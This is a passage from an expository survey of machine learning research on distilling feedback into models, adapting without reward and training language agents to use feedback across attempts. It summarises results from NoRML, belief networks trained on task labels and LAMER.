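On the Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path tasks, training with critiques but without either new method did no better than training on single attempts. Both new methods more than doubled the score. The gains in maths were much smaller. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a rise from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent amounts to less than one extra problem.

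Song, Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary multi-turn training improves second attempts but does little for first attempts. On Binary Matrix, however, multi-turn training raised the first-attempt score to 95.0 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for single-attempt training.

They also replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves, this made little difference to the first attempts of a model with ordinary multi-turn training, as one would expect if the critiques were not affecting those attempts. With self-distillation, full critiques worked better than the correctness statement alone, probably because they lead to better second attempts, which give the student more to learn from.

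A model trained to predict critiques can also write its own critiques in deployment and use them to revise its answer. In tests on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, this improved the answers for a few rounds, and then the gains levelled off. No outside critic can mislead the model, but its critiques contain only what it could already work out from the question and its answer.

### What the student learns and what it loses

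Distillation changes the model's weights, so it can also damage earlier abilities. Zuin and colleagues measured acquisition (the gain in accuracy on the new task) and retention (the change in the average score on five general benchmarks) in 1,200 training runs on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. In the main runs, the teacher's extra information was a worked solution, so the results concern distillation in general more than feedback on the student's own answers.

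Three of the five tasks refined what the models already did: calling software tools, answering chemistry questions and locating people on a grid. The other two contradicted it, by rotating the compass or writing arithmetic in base nine. On those two, training on the teacher's responses gave a median of 8 points more acquisition than training on the student's, while retention differed by less than a point. A student that still follows the old rule seldom writes text in which the new rule would come up, so the teacher has few useful places to correct it.

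Updating the teacher also helped, up to a point. After each step, its weights can move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the student's:

$$\theta^*_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^* + \alpha\,\theta.$$

A slowly moving teacher incorporates what the student has learned, but it also picks up the student's mistakes and teaches them back. On base-nine arithmetic, tuning the teacher's update rate $\alpha$ raised Qwen's acquisition by 42.0 points over a fixed teacher and lowered retention by only 0.6 points. At the fastest rate, $\alpha = 0.25$, training on the teacher's responses using the divergence in the example above left Qwen at or below its accuracy before training on every task.

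Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student directly on the worked solutions, had the highest acquisition on most tasks, but on those tasks it lowered retention by 3 to 21 points. Most distillation settings retained more than fine-tuning did for the same acquisition.

The general benchmarks behind these retention scores do not count errors on the ordinary grid task. That task uses the same questions as the rotated one but has different answers, so a student that has learned the rotated compass must get the ordinary questions wrong. This loss is deliberate in the experiment, but it would matter if the convention changed back, because removing a rule stored in the weights takes more training, whereas an operator can delete an instruction from a prompt in a moment.

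### Adapting from transitions alone

A policy can sometimes adapt in deployment without any reward, because how its actions change the state shows what is different from training. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk while a tracking system measures how far it has gone. In deployment the robot has no tracking system, and a motor may fail or a sensor may drift.

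Their method extends MAML, which trains a policy's starting weights so that a single update on a new task produces a good policy. MAML calculates that update from rewards. NoRML (No-Reward Meta Learning) replaces them with the output of a second network, $A_\psi$, which receives only a state, an action and the next state. If $u_t$ is the output of $A_\psi$ for step $t$, the updated weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t u_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

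Here $\alpha$ is the size of the update, and $\theta_{\text{offset}}$ is a fixed change to the weights, the same for every task. This offset lets the policy explore widely during the trial runs and act more consistently afterwards. Training adjusts $\theta$, $\theta_{\text{offset}}$ and $\psi$ so that the updated policy earns a high true reward. Training therefore requires the reward, but the update in deployment does not use it. Unlike the frozen policies in the earlier sections, this policy changes its weights after deployment.

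In the simplest test, an agent on a plane has to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but an unknown rotation changes the direction of every action. If the agent tries to move right and goes up instead, it can infer a rotation of 90 degrees. The learned $A_\psi$ was highest for moves towards the goal, even though it never received the reward as input. When the true reward was −1 per step until the agent reached the goal, MAML's performance fell sharply, while NoRML still learned a useful $A_\psi$.

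The next test was Cartpole with an angle sensor that could be wrong by up to 10 degrees. NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum return of 500, and NoRML needed less training to do so. A single policy trained across all the sensor errors, without adaptation, could not solve the task. That policy had no memory, so a recurrent policy might still solve the task by inferring the error from its history, like the policies that infer the push in Wind.

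In the last test, a fault could swap the outputs of a simulated cheetah's two hip motors. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues found that NoRML achieved a much higher return than MAML and adapted reasonably well after a single trial run, whereas MAML needed at least five. Here the policy without adaptation achieved a similar return to NoRML, but the cheetah's body rocked more as it ran. The test included only two conditions, normal and swapped, and all three tests were simulations.

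NoRML assumes that the goal stays the same. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on NoRML, notes that NoRML also requires the change to show up in the states, actions and next states. Suppose the agent's goal moves from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and nothing else changes. Every action still has the same effect, so $A_\psi$ gives the same values and the update produces the same policy. The agent still goes to (1, 0), two units from the new goal.

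When every possible task has the same transitions, observing them gives the agent no evidence about which task it faces. As in the Bayesian calculation near the beginning, its belief about the goal does not change however long it explores. A better update rule could not solve this problem, because the agent needs a reward, an instruction or some other sign of the goal.

### Task labels in training only

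Humplik and colleagues also use information in training that the agent lacks in deployment, but they do not remove its need for reward. The designer of a set of training tasks knows which task each episode uses. Humplik and colleagues train a separate belief network $b$ to predict this label $w$ from the agent's history $\tau$ of observations, actions and rewards, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log b(w \mid \tau)\right].$$

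If the same history can occur in several tasks, the loss is lowest when the network predicts the probability of each task given that history. Minimising the loss therefore trains the network to approximate the Bayesian belief over tasks. The policy acts on the network's internal representation of this belief, and the labels are needed only during training.

Labels helped in most of the tests. In four simulated environments with unknown goals or target speeds, the agent trained with full task descriptions did better than every agent trained without labels. It also did best in Numpad, where a rolling robot must discover a hidden order for visiting tiles on a three-by-three grid and remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. Weaker labels, such as the task's index number or an expert's actions, helped less in Numpad. Labels did not help an agent trained with PPO in Semicircle, a simple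 target-finding task, probably because the belief network had too little varied data.

In deployment the agent still needs its past observations, actions and rewards. In the Noisy target environment, it looks for an invisible goal, and every second step gives a reward of 1 with a probability that falls with distance from the goal. Without those rewards it would have no evidence of where the goal is. Losing rewards matters less in Numpad because the tiles light up while the robot visits them in the right order, so its observations also contain evidence about the task. The agent learns from the labels how to interpret its history, and where reward is the only evidence in that history, training on the labels may make the agent respond more strongly to false rewards.

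### Training a language model to use feedback

LAMER takes the opposite approach from distillation. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a language model to improve over several attempts in deployment. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position, with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt. Its weights stay fixed between attempts in deployment.

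In training, an action receives credit for later attempts as well as its own. At step $t$ of attempt $n$, the return is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from the rest of the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later one, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The default discount between attempts, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, is 0.6. If the first attempt earns 0 and the second earns 1, the actions in the first receive a credit of 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give them 0, even if the failure had revealed how to succeed.

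Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts by LAMER and by GiGPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

| Task and method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
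| Sokoban, LAMER | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, LAMER | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop, LAMER | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LAMER did worse on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop but much better by the third. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training, but LAMER took about twice as long to train because its attempts had to run one after another. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, LAMER also did better on two types of task that were absent from training. It succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1 per cent for the other method, and on 50.2 per cent of tasks that involved moving two objects, against 36.0 per cent.

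Some of the improvement over three attempts may come from variety rather than feedback. LAMER's attempts varied more than those of the ordinary method, and variety alone raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Jiang and colleagues also tested different contents for the model's memory between attempts. On Sokoban, the success rate within three attempts was 34.8 per cent when the model remembered only its earlier attempts, 56.4 per cent with only its reflections and 55.9 per cent with both. The reflections clearly helped, but the researchers did not test an empty memory, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of feedback from that of variety.

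Even if the score were hidden, the presence of an earlier attempt in this model's prompt would imply that the attempt had failed, because a new attempt begins only after a failure. If the software wrongly recorded a success as a failure, the model would be asked to explain a mistake it had not made, and might then abandon a plan that worked.

### The price of independence

A student without a reward input can neither learn from rewards in deployment nor be misled by them. In the bandit, the student's average of 0.50 is midway between the reward-led policy's 0.68 with true rewards and 0.32 with inverted ones. The reward-led policy therefore does better on average if fewer than half of all deployments have inverted rewards, though an operator who cares most about the worst case might still prefer the student. The lamp example has no such tradeoff, because a student that uses the lamp is always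 right.

LAMER's results allow a similar calculation for language models. Suppose some tasks in deployment allow three attempts with feedback, and the rest allow only one. On MineSweeper, LAMER scores 7.9 points lower than GiGPO on the single-attempt tasks and 19.3 points higher on the others, so it solves more tasks overall if more than about 29 per cent of them allow three attempts. The figure for Webshop is also about 29 per cent. False feedback would raise these percentages, but these experiments don't show by how much.

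Designers can also keep the reward input and try to limit the harm. They can use random masking or learned reward models when rewards may be missing, and adversarial training when rewards may be false.

Unlike Byrd and colleagues' racing student, the models that Song, Chen and colleagues trained can still receive feedback in deployment, because the network that answers without critiques is the same one that learned to revise its answers in response to them. If someone inserts a false critique into the prompt, the model may well act on it. The model is independent of feedback only as long as the surrounding software keeps critiques out.

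The quality of feedback in training also matters more when the student won't receive feedback in deployment. If the critiques are wrong and the training reward does not expose the error, training can build the mistakes into the student's weights, and clearing the prompt will not remove them. If the goal later changes and nothing in the student's observations indicates the change, the developer has to collect new feedback and retrain the student.
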